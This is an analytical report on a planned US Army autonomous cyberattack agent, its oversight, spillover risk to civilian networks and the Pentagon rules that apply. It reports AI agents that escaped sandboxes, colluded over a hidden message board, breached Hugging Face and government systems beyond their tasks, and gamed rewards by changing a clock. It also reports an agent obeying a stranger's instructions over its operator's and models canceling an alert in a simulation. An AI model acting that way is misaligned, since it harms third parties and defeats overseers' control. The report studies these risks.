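ECHOTRIBBLE would make an attack's risk harder to estimate. IKE calculated the risk of a particular attack that its users proposed. With ECHOTRIBBLE, a commander might know the target and the triggers but not the route, because the software would choose that later. An estimate would have to cover every network the software might pass through, including ones nobody at ARCYBER knew about.

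### Task Force Lexington

ARCYBER's current agents come from Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten soldiers and civilians that the command set up in April 2026. According to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, the group develops and trains the agents and builds their "harnesses", or scaffolding. It created its first trained agents in about 45 days.

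Each agent has a cyber force job, such as data engineer or host analyst, and must meet the same training standard as a human in that job. It starts in a sandbox, an isolated system where its mistakes do no harm. It then works on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network while a person watches, and the task force retrains it when it makes a mistake. By August, ARCYBER had an agentic red team and 17 "agentic mission elements" that search the Pentagon's network.

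A board within ARCYBER decides which tasks an agent may do without supervision. According to Lawrence, Eubank said in October that no agent had yet "strayed." The agents had narrow jobs on networks that the Army controls, where an operator could see what they did and turn them off. Their record is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence of how an agent would behave on an adversary's network.

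Eubank also said in August that ARCYBER had "purposely" avoided the best commercial models for this work, partly because of their cost and a lack of AI governance. If the same policy applied to ECHOTRIBBLE, it would be more likely to use an open-weight model. But a company outside the task force will build ECHOTRIBBLE, and that company may not have to follow the policy.

No public evidence connects the task force to ECHOTRIBBLE. ArCTIC is running that purchase.

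### Whether Eubank's statement covers offense

On 19 August 2026, at the AFCEA conference in Augusta, Eubank said that people were responsible for all risk and that ARCYBER had not "turned any agents loose" to assume it themselves. Most of his examples were defensive, so he may have meant only defensive agents.

His other remarks make that reading unlikely. AFCEA quotes him as saying that "humans are in and on the loop as we operate, defend and attack". In October he told an Army conference in Washington that the guardrails for agents drew on what people had learned about defending a network and "attacking a network". Ceder also reports that Eubank said ARCYBER used AI to attack networks as well as defend them.

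One of the jobs the task force has given to agents, exploitation analyst, is also partly offensive. In the US government's list of cyber jobs, an exploitation analyst looks for ways into the networks of intelligence targets. However, an agent could do the analysis without entering one.

The statement's wording therefore covers offense, but it is less clear how much offensive work the agents did. "Attack" could mean the red team's tests, and "operate, defend and attack" may just be a general's standard summary of the command's mission. There is no public example of an ARCYBER agent attacking a foreign network.

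In October, Eubank said that "all work right now" was "safeguarded human-in-the-loop". Ceder explains that soldiers watched the agents perform routine tasks and that each team of agents checked in with its human team daily. A daily check-in is not approval of each action, so this sounds more like monitoring the agents with the power to stop them. At the speed Eubank claimed, an agent could do about three months of an officer's work between check-ins, and the monitoring would be loose if nobody looked at the agents during that time.

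### Whether the statements and the papers can both hold

Eubank's statements and the ECHOTRIBBLE papers are consistent because they concern different times. He was describing the agents ARCYBER had "right now, today", while the papers describe software that ARCYBER wanted to buy. The Army had chosen a bid only four days before he spoke in October, and no contract was public at that time.

He also never promised that supervision would stay as it was. In August he said that his staff met every day to ask whether a given risk was one for a person or for an agent, which implies that some risks would go to agents. In October he said the task was to learn how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". ECHOTRIBBLE would be consistent with that plan, though giving an agent minimal oversight on an adversary's network would be a large step.

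Once the software is in use, it will be harder for humans to be both responsible for all risk and "in and on the loop" when ARCYBER attacks. They could still be responsible for all risk, since an officer can answer for the triggers and the decision to release the software, much as an officer answers for a missile after launch. But that officer might have no way to notice or stop a mistake. For a mission on an air-gapped network, the claim that humans are "in and on the loop" would be false unless the Army counted setting the triggers as being in the loop.

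The Army could keep the claim true on connected networks by making the software get approval before it neutralizes anything. This would take only one or two messages, so the software would be only slightly easier to detect. The known papers neither require this nor rule it out.

ECHOTRIBBLE also differs from the Army's defensive agents in the records it would keep. DefenseScoop reported that the Army's request for IRON, its planned defensive tool, calls for a "complete and automated audit trail" of every action. ECHOTRIBBLE is supposed to report as little as possible and then delete itself. It could keep a full record while it worked and send a short version at the end, but on an air-gapped network even the short version would be lost unless someone recovered it.

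This would be a particular problem for ARCYBER's board, which gives agents more freedom after people have watched them work. ECHOTRIBBLE's supervisors could watch it closely only on test networks. Even if it did well there, the board would learn little from its real missions about whether it should have the same freedom on the next mission.

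## Why an agent might attack the wrong system

Because ECHOTRIBBLE's supervisors could see so little of a real mission, the Army would have to prevent most mistakes before releasing the software. Two specialists gave The Intercept different reasons why that may be hard.

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that it was "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous AI a mandate to neutralize threats, given how current AI is known to fail. He said that AI systems had already "knowingly" attacked systems that were not their intended targets. Krueger founded Evitable, which campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, so he would probably object to even much safer projects, but anyone can check his claim about past attacks.

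William Marcellino, a behavioral scientist who studies military AI at the research organization RAND, was more concerned about the AI's judgment. In Bot Mutiny's summary, he said publicly available AI lacks the deep knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognize a bad idea. If operators give a powerful system like this a goal and build poor scaffolding around it, there is a real chance it will pursue the goal in a way they did not intend.

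Krueger's word "knowingly" implies that a system can recognize a wrong target and attack it anyway, while Marcellino's argument implies that it may not recognize the mistake. Better information about the target and its surroundings would help a lot if Marcellino is right, but much less if Krueger is.

The Intercept cited four incidents from 2026 as evidence of the danger. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents were responsible for three of them, and outside researchers attribute the fourth to OpenAI.

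### The Hugging Face breach

The best documented case is the breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Each task required an agent to find and exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

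OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were stuck on their tasks got around both restrictions. They left messages for each other in a shared software service, reached the internet through it, and searched for the answers, which some inferred Hugging Face might have. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into dozens of its servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also gained administrative control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

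In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had told the agents to hack practice software, and they hacked a real company instead. The Intercept and Markovic both described the agents in these incidents as having no instruction to attack anything, which is not quite right for this one. The instruction makes the case more relevant to ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would also have orders to attack one thing and the ability to attack others.

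Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and went public three days before OpenAI's own security alert on 19 July. When OpenAI came forward on 21 July, Hugging Face had already blamed an autonomous AI agent but did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the same service to communicate, but the staff on call advised there was no need to stop it. OpenAI later called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that it "should never have occurred". It said the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

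### Three searches for information

The other agents seem to have been looking up facts. In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. It retrieved some non-public data, read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small test file on the server.

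SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed. The break-in happened on 18 June, US time. OpenAI found it by mid-August, during a review of billions of past runs, but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, in an email to a public inbox. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the agent reached four government systems in all, and that OpenAI admitted it should have shared its early findings sooner.

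RubyGems is a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) reports that agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages to it on 11 and 12 May. The malicious packages collected information from the websites of UK local governments, which confused security companies because the information was already public. The agents also tried to steal RubyGems users' credentials, and it is not known whether they succeeded. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days.

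The RubyGems team noticed the uploads immediately, but the link to OpenAI took four months to emerge. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, which suggests a connection, but anyone could have chosen those names. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, was more convinced by the resemblance to an earlier incident on public wikis, which OpenAI had confirmed its agents caused. According to the researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible. The researchers had no access to the agents' instructions or reasoning, so the claim that this was a research task is inferred from what the packages collected.

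The attempt on the US Education Department was the least serious of the four. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a department website of school statistics. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) matched the requests to a question in a public test of web research, about which of four states had the most school counselors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. At one point the agents made a crude attempt to get around the site's filters, but it failed.

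Cable and colleagues found the attempt in the records of a web archive the agents had used, and reported it to the department on 25 September. The department said it had seen no effect on its services. OpenAI acknowledged the same day that its agents had probed US government websites (Bacon, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*).

OpenAI did not stop the agents in time in any of these cases, although it owned the computers they ran on and kept records of what they did. The Army would have neither advantage on an adversary's network.

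The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Harvey and Youssef reported in *'Never bring a knife to a gunfight'* that, after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into three other organizations' systems.

### Four possible causes

An agent might attack the wrong system because its goal rewards any route to success, because nobody told it about a boundary, because it ignored a boundary it had been given, or because it mistook one system for another. The table shows how well each incident supports each explanation.

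| Incident | Any route rewarded | Boundary never stated | Boundary ignored | Target mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Strong support | Little support | Some support | No sign |
| Australia | Likely | Likely | Unclear | No sign |
| RubyGems | Likely | Possible | Unclear | No sign |
| Education Department | Likely | Likely | Unclear | No sign |

**Training can reward cheating.** Developers train agents partly by scoring their results and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behavior more common. If the score depends only on the answer, an agent that steals the correct answer scores as well as one that works it out. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, and OpenAI named it as a main cause of the Hugging Face breach.

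OpenAI found that the model most responsible for the breach had learned similar habits in training. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer and changed its clock. It received a positive score for this, which made similar behavior more likely.

Impossible tasks made the problem much worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that were allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the message board.

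ECHOTRIBBLE could easily be given an impossible task. If the adversary had unplugged the target the day before, an agent trained to persist might keep widening its search or attack a similar system instead. OpenAI now trains its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task cannot be done. ECHOTRIBBLE would often have nobody to ask, so it would need to be able to give up on its own.

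Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face already had the correct answer. They had read about the test online and believed that the scoring also checked how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, but the agents continued a serious attack for days trying to pass it. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent that could not tell whether it had neutralized its target might similarly do more damage than the mission required.

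**An agent may not have been told that a system is off limits.** A person asked to look up medical spending would know not to break into a government server, but an agent may need to be told. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), gives the example of an AI assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list in order to book gym classes for its user. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it.

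Marcellino's argument predicts this failure, which probably contributed to the Australian and Education Department cases. A developer can reduce the risk for a research agent with one broad rule against breaking into anything. The Army could not use that rule, because ECHOTRIBBLE's job is to break into systems. It would need rules that separate permitted break-ins from forbidden ones, and would have to think of the forbidden ones in advance.

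An agent might recognize that a system is outside its task and attack it anyway. During the Hugging Face breach, one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", then went back to looking for a solution. Another agent noted that its task did not cover Hugging Face and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorization. In both cases, the task and the sandbox set the limit, whether or not anyone had also written it down as a rule.

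These passages are the best evidence for Krueger's "knowingly". A model's written reasoning does not fully explain why it acts, but here the relevant information was present and did not prevent the attack. Some other agents read the same message board and refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". At least some of the agents could therefore recognize a bad idea, which is evidence against the simplest version of Marcellino's argument, but the agents did not do so reliably or did not always act on it.

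The exchange about "GO" matters for software that copies itself. If ECHOTRIBBLE's copies could message each other, one copy's mistake could spread to the rest, and an adversary who learned to imitate the messages might be able to redirect the copies.

OpenAI has reported a clearer example of an agent breaking a written rule. The day before it disclosed its role in the breach, the company said that powerful models had tried to break out of sandboxes when left to run for a long time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In one case, OpenAI had told a model to publish some results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model then read a stranger's public instructions to submit such results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It followed those instead of its operator's, and spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so.

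None of the four incidents shows an agent mistaking one system for another. The agents on Hugging Face's servers had correctly identified whose servers they were. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about this mistake, which may be the one that matters most for a weapon with a target list.

Mistaken identity is a serious problem even for accurate software, because most machines on a network are not the target. If the software searched a network of 1,000 machines for one target and wrongly identified 1% of the others as the target, it would pick out about ten wrong machines along with the right one. The Army could reduce this error by requiring several pieces of matching evidence. It would still need up-to-date intelligence, because an agent can follow its triggers perfectly and attack a computer that has a new owner.

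### The remark about killing

Krueger also told Biddle that AIs in simulations "have even proven willing to kill to achieve their goals". He did not name the simulations, but he was probably thinking of an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025, in which models from several companies managed the email of a fictional firm. An executive who planned to replace the model became trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Most of the models tested canceled it in at least some runs.

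If he meant that experiment, his statement is accurate but needs context. Anthropic's researchers said they had deliberately built an artificial situation in which the model's goal conflicted with the executive's survival. The result shows that models could make such a choice under pressure, but not how often they would in real use, and the models are now more than a year old. The Hugging Face breach is much better evidence about ECHOTRIBBLE because the systems were real and the task was hacking.

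### Whether better scaffolding would help

A supporter of ECHOTRIBBLE could reply that none of these agents was a military product. At the time of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had turned off many safeguards to measure everything its models could do. The agent in Australia also lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Neither agent had gone through military testing or carried a list of permitted targets. The Army could test its agents, give them such a list, and build scaffolding that blocked attacks on anything else.

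OpenAI's figures support this reply. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise the surrounding systems during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the scaffolding and standing instructions of ChatGPT, OpenAI's consumer product. It also found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

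But a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. If, say, 20% of runs would otherwise compromise something, 0.2% still would, and 500 runs would have about a 63% chance of at least one failure. OpenAI also made these measurements after the fact, when it knew what behavior to look for, and the next failure may be of a different kind.

ChatGPT's safeguards would also be hard to transfer to ECHOTRIBBLE. They can treat almost any attempt to break into a computer as a warning sign, while the Army's would have to allow some attempts and block others that look nearly identical. OpenAI's monitoring system alerts people, who are now supposed to pause a run if they cannot rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes. That system would not work in its current form for an agent that rarely communicates. The Army could have a second program stop the agent automatically, but on an air-gapped network that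 program would have to travel with the agent, which would make the agent larger.

Biddle pointed out that AI companies have found it difficult to restrict what autonomous agents do. OpenAI had this problem in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach. On 5 and 6 July, after agents had taken over the shared software service and caused it to fail, OpenAI removed their access and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet and rebuilt their message board.

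A target list would work best if ordinary code outside the model blocked any command against a machine not on the list. This check would be much stronger than an instruction to the model because it would not depend on the model's judgment. It would be strongest if the model stayed on an Army server, because the check could stay there too. On an air-gapped network, the check would have to run on the adversary's computers, where the agent or the adversary might be able to alter it.

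The Army would also have to decide what to put on the list. Listing every machine the agent was allowed to enter would prevent most wrong attacks, but the Army would need to know the network in advance, and the agent would have little left to find. If the list named only the final target, the agent could still choose what to break into on the way, which is the danger that security executive Hyrum Anderson described to The Intercept.

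## How damage could reach civilian networks

Hyrum Anderson co-founded and runs the AI security firm Abundant, and earlier worked in cybersecurity at Microsoft and for the US government. Bot Mutiny quotes him as asking, "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" He gave the example of an adversary that has set up its command and control inside a US water utility. Software on its way to the target might take the utility down too.

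### Why an adversary would be inside a water utility

Hackers rarely attack from their own computers. They break into other people's machines and pass their instructions through them, so the victim sees traffic from an ordinary company rather than a foreign military. A small firm's server or an office router suits this because it is always on and hardly anyone checks it.

An adversary may also break into a utility because the utility itself is the target. The China-linked group Volt Typhoon passed traffic through hundreds of old routers in US homes and small offices, and it also spent more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. US agencies believe the group wants to be able to disrupt such utilities in a future crisis.

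If the adversary's software runs on a utility's computer, the military target and the civilian system are the same machine, and the harm depends on what the Army's software does to it. Deleting only the adversary's program would leave the computer running. The FBI did this around the end of 2023 to routers that Volt Typhoon had infected. It had a court's permission and first tested its commands on the same router models, and the Justice Department said the routers kept working normally. ECHOTRIBBLE might reach a computer that nobody had tested it on, and shutting that computer down would be simpler than cleaning it.

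Anderson's example is American, but most of the bystanders would probably be in other countries, since the Army wants to use the software on adversaries' networks. The Army would usually know less about a foreign clinic or water company than about one at home.

### How harm reaches bystanders

Damage could spread to civilian networks most directly through a shared machine, because one physical server in a cloud data center often runs systems for many unrelated customers. The Washington Post reported in 2010 that US military hackers had accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas in 2008 when they took down an online forum used by extremists. People planned and carried out that operation, so this risk existed before AI agents.

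Copies of an agent can also spread beyond their target. Networks that look separate are often connected through suppliers, remote maintenance and employees' laptops. A copy that started in an adversary's ministry might follow a contractor's connection to the contractor's other customers, some of which could be hospitals. If these networks used similar equipment, an attack that worked on one would probably work on the others.

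Bystanders can suffer even when the software attacks only the right machine, because other services may depend on it. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, apparently to cut the Ukrainian military's communications. A German company lost its remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines that used the same satellite service. The turbines kept turning, but a hospital that lost its connection might have been less able to function. A list of permitted targets cannot prevent this kind of harm unless the people who write it know who depends on each machine.

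### What happened to US water utilities in 2026

Hackers attacked control equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026, according to a state government statement quoted in *CISA Urges Utilities to Remove Internet-Exposed PLCs After Minnesota Attacks* (Paganini, 2026). Utilities in at least a dozen states eventually reported incidents to the FBI (Water Online, *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat*). US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible for the Minnesota attack but had not reached a definite conclusion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

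These attacks were deliberate and not cases of spillover, but they show what can happen when someone disables a utility's equipment.

The hackers targeted programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes how they changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, which stopped the utilities from monitoring or controlling the devices. At least one victim also found changes to the controllers' programs. Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* cites a federal report that the wider campaign led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

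Most of what the hackers did was reversible, since a technician can reset a password or an address, but the flooding was not. The Army's papers reportedly allow for disabling a target "temporarily". Even a temporary failure of a computer that runs a pump can do lasting physical damage.

The agencies also found that the effects varied depending on whether a controller ran equipment or only monitored it. An agent might find two controllers that looked alike on the network and have no good way to tell which could be switched off safely.

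Small utilities are poorly equipped to handle a mistake like this. The United States has about 152,000 public drinking water systems. Many have small staffs who rely on remote connections because they cannot visit every pump and tank, according to American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable*. Some of their equipment is decades old and may not support modern security features. When hackers got into the controllers in July, utilities shut the controllers down and sent workers to operate the equipment by hand. Officials said the water had remained safe to drink. Manual operation is therefore a safeguard, as long as staff notice the problem and enough of them can reach the pumps.

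In April, before the July attacks, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) and three other federal agencies warned water systems that hackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting and sometimes disrupting their equipment. The EPA had tried to strengthen the industry's defenses with an order in 2023, but withdrew it after Republican-led states and industry groups sued, according to SEJ's *Hacks on U.S. Water Supply Follow Years of Warnings and Neglect* (2026).

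Volunteers now provide some of the help. DiMolfetta reported in *Local water utilities are under cyber attack* (2026) that the National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer security project, are developing a package of protections that water providers can adopt one after another. In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), three security specialists argue that smaller systems need hands-on help and federal support to get it.

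Anderson's concern extends beyond water. He said that many organizations, including small businesses and law firms, have no cybersecurity professional on staff, and he worried that they would be attacked directly or caught in the "blast radius". A law firm could permanently lose its clients' files if it has only one copy.

### Three earlier cases

Self-spreading software has affected bystanders since the early days of the internet. The table compares the Morris worm and Stuxnet with NotPetya, a destructive program that the US and British governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

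| Software | Intended target | Actual spread | Damage | Built-in limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm (1988) | No particular computer | Thousands of computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet | Slow or unusable computers; from $200 to over $53,000 in costs per site | A check for existing copies, which it sometimes ignored |
| Stuxnet (found in 2010) | Centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant | About 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran | Perhaps 1,000 centrifuges, with little harm elsewhere | A check for specific equipment, an end date and a limit on copying from USB sticks |
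| NotPetya (2017) | Organizations in Ukraine | More than 60 countries | About $10 billion, by a White House estimate | No known check on who or where the victim was |

Robert Morris apparently did not intend any damage. He worried that administrators would block the worm by making their computers falsely report that they already had a copy, so he had it install itself anyway one time in seven. When he realized what was happening, a friend helped him send out instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that the instructions reached most people too late.

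Stuxnet's developers were much more careful, but their most important limit, the equipment check, only prevented damage and did not stop the worm from copying itself. Symantec, a security company, traced about 12,000 infections to five organizations in Iran. The oil company Chevron later found Stuxnet in its network and said it had done no harm there. Owners of infected computers still had to find and remove the worm, and they could not know at first that it was harmless to them.

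The earliest known version of Stuxnet had few ways to spread. Its developers added many more in later versions, presumably because they were having trouble reaching the plant. The Army could also be tempted to relax its limits on ECHOTRIBBLE if an early version kept missing its targets.

NotPetya first spread through an update to Ukrainian tax software. International companies with offices in Ukraine used the software, and NotPetya spread from those offices through the companies' internal networks. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. A hospital network in Pennsylvania lost some of its most important computer systems for about a week.

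The attackers probably could have been more selective. The security company ESET found that the attackers' earlier access to the tax software let them collect the official number that identifies each Ukrainian organization, so they knew a good deal about whose computers they could reach. NotPetya did not use this information to spare anyone. Specialists still disagree about whether the attackers misjudged how far it would spread or wanted to punish companies that did business in Ukraine.

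The Army would presumably want something closer to Stuxnet, whose developers tried to avoid damage elsewhere. But their equipment check worked so well partly because hardly any other site in the world had the same arrangement of machines. If ECHOTRIBBLE's target were a Windows 11 PC in an office, millions of other computers would look much like it, so the Army would need a detail that identified that one PC.

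### How small errors add up

An illustrative calculation shows why a low error rate may not be low enough. The numbers are invented, because no public document gives real ones. Suppose the software examines 200 machines that it should leave alone, and has a 0.5% chance of wrongly attacking each. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

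Now suppose that a separate check catches nine of every ten errors before the software acts. The chance of a wrong attack on each machine falls to 0.05%, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10, or about 10%.

The check is worth having, but even with it, the chance would rise to about 39% if the software copied itself more widely and examined 1,000 machines.

Both results depend on errors being independent, but real errors often have a common cause. Suppose that in one mission out of 200, a single mistaken rule makes the software attack all 200 machines it examines. The software still attacks an average of one wrong machine per mission, as in the first calculation, but the chance of any wrong attack in a given mission is now only 0.5%. Assuming independence can therefore make small accidents look too likely and very large ones look almost impossible. NotPetya was one of the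 very large ones, since every copy lacked the same check.

The check may not be independent of the software either. If both rely on the same out-of-date list of addresses, the check will miss any errors that come from the list. If half of all errors came from the list and the check caught nine in ten of the others, the chance of at least one wrong attack would be about 42%, not 10%. A good check needs a different source of information, such as a physical feature of the target that the software can measure directly.

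### Which limits would still work

The four main ways to limit software like this are to make it check its target, give it an expiry date, limit its copying, and keep a way to recall it. Stuxnet and the Morris worm each had limits, well designed or not, that were the same in every copy. The table shows how well each limit would work in software that might rewrite itself and would rarely report back.

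| Limit | If the software rewrites itself | If it seldom reports |
|---|---|---|
| Target check | Works only if every version keeps it intact | Works, but may rely on old intelligence |
| Expiry date | Works only if every version keeps it and the clock is right | Works |
| Limit on copying | One faulty version can remove it | Works for each line of copies, but not for a running total |
| Recall | Some versions may no longer recognize the order | Mostly fails |

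An expiry date is the most dependable of these for software that is out of contact, because it works without receiving a message. It still depends on the computer's clock, which may be wrong. An agent could also change the clock, as one of OpenAI's agents did in training. Expiry dates also don't prevent fast damage. NotPetya did most of its harm within hours, so a one-week limit would have made almost no difference.

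A limit on copying can work without communication if each copy carries a count of how many generations may follow it. If every copy makes three more, raising the limit from three generations to five increases the maximum from 40 copies to 364. But a single copy that loses the count could spread without limit, as could its descendants.

Spreading malware has been shut down remotely at least once, by luck. In May 2017 a worm called WannaCry spread around the world, and each copy tried to contact a particular web address before doing damage. A British security researcher noticed that nobody owned the address and registered it. After that, copies that got an answer from the address shut down. The Army could deliberately build in a similar shutdown order that only it could issue. But the software would have to check for the order regularly, and each check would give a defender another chance to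 notice the software.

The Army could reverse the rule, so that a copy stops unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. This would be much safer if the connection fails, but it would rule out air-gapped targets. An air gap helps contain the copies, although Stuxnet showed that people can carry software across one on USB sticks.

The most promising design would put the expiry date, copy count and target check in fixed code that the AI model could not edit. Army testers could examine that code once and know that every copy had it. With this design, the Army could not let a model write complete new versions of the software during a mission. On a connected network, the Army could also require its own server to approve each new copy.

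Even this design assumes that the model cannot get around the fixed code, and agents have already escaped OpenAI's sandboxes. None of the four limits would protect a service that depends on a correctly chosen target. People would have to identify such services before the mission and decide whether the attack was worth the harm.

### If an adversary captures a copy

Self-deletion would not always prevent an adversary from obtaining the software. A copy might crash before deleting itself, or enter a computer whose owner was already recording all activity on it.

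Foreign hackers have probably captured and reused US hacking tools before. In 2019 Symantec reported that hackers linked to China had used versions of the Equation Group's tools at least a year before those tools became public. Most researchers believe the Equation Group is part of the National Security Agency (NSA). Symantec thought the hackers might have reconstructed the tools after watching an attack.

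The public leak did far more damage. In April 2017 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools reportedly stolen from the NSA. WannaCry used one of them to spread in May, disrupting about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, and NotPetya used the same tool in June. Microsoft had released a fix in March, before the leak, but many organizations had not installed it.

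ECHOTRIBBLE could be easier to reuse than Stuxnet was. To use Stuxnet against different equipment, someone with expert knowledge had to write new code for the damaging part. An agent that accepts goals and triggers might only need to be given different ones. Encryption and a requirement for the Army's authorization would make this harder, but an adversary with a captured copy would have plenty of time to try to remove them.

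How much an adversary gained from a captured copy would depend on the agent's design. If the AI model stayed on an Army server, the copy would be a small program with little intelligence of its own. A copy that carried its model would give away more, but a country with skilled hackers can already download capable models, so the model might add little. The adversary would gain much more if the copy revealed previously unknown flaws in common software, because anyone who learned of them could attack any organization that used that software.

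The organizations slowest to install fixes would be the most exposed, and old equipment in small utilities may no longer receive them. The Army could limit the harm by telling the software's makers about a flaw as soon as it learned that an adversary had a copy of an agent. But if a copy that seldom reported went silent, the Army could not easily tell whether it had deleted itself, crashed or been captured by an adversary.

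## Which laws and Pentagon rules apply

Before the Army could use ECHOTRIBBLE, its lawyers would have to review the software as a weapon, and someone above ARCYBER would have to authorize each operation. But the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons does not cover ECHOTRIBBLE, so it is largely up to the Army whether the software has an expiry date or a reliable target check.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

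The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets the rules for weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 text excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", although its coverage of lethal and non-lethal force, physical or not, would otherwise seem to include a hacking agent.

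*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the previous version of the directive also exempted cyber weapons. It added that, contrary to a common belief, the directive did not require a human "in the loop". The standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer could arguably meet that standard by choosing the target and the conditions in advance.

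Without the exclusion, ECHOTRIBBLE might have needed approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before soldiers received it. It would also have had to meet design rules that conflict with the Army's wish list. Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. It must also give operators clear information about its status and a way to switch it off. An agent on an air-gapped network could stop at a preset time, but it could not meet the rules on status and switching off.

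The Army might not have needed the senior approvals anyway. The directive waives them for autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment under the Pentagon's policy on non-lethal weapons. Software that shuts down a server might qualify, depending on how lawyers read that policy. The design and testing rules would still have applied, so losing them matters more.

### The 2026 order to rewrite it

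On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). No update had been publicly reported by early December. The 2023 version, with its cyber exclusion, therefore appears to still be in force, although the Pentagon could have issued a new one without publishing it.

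The rewrite could change how the directive applies to ECHOTRIBBLE, but the public debate has mostly been about other weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* linked concern over the rewrite to the Pentagon's use of AI in large operations in Venezuela and Iran. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that picks targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring more software under the directive, but not hacking tools unless the Pentagon also removed their exclusion.

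NSPM-11 itself has no such exclusion. It requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it when necessary. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles also call for the ability to deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

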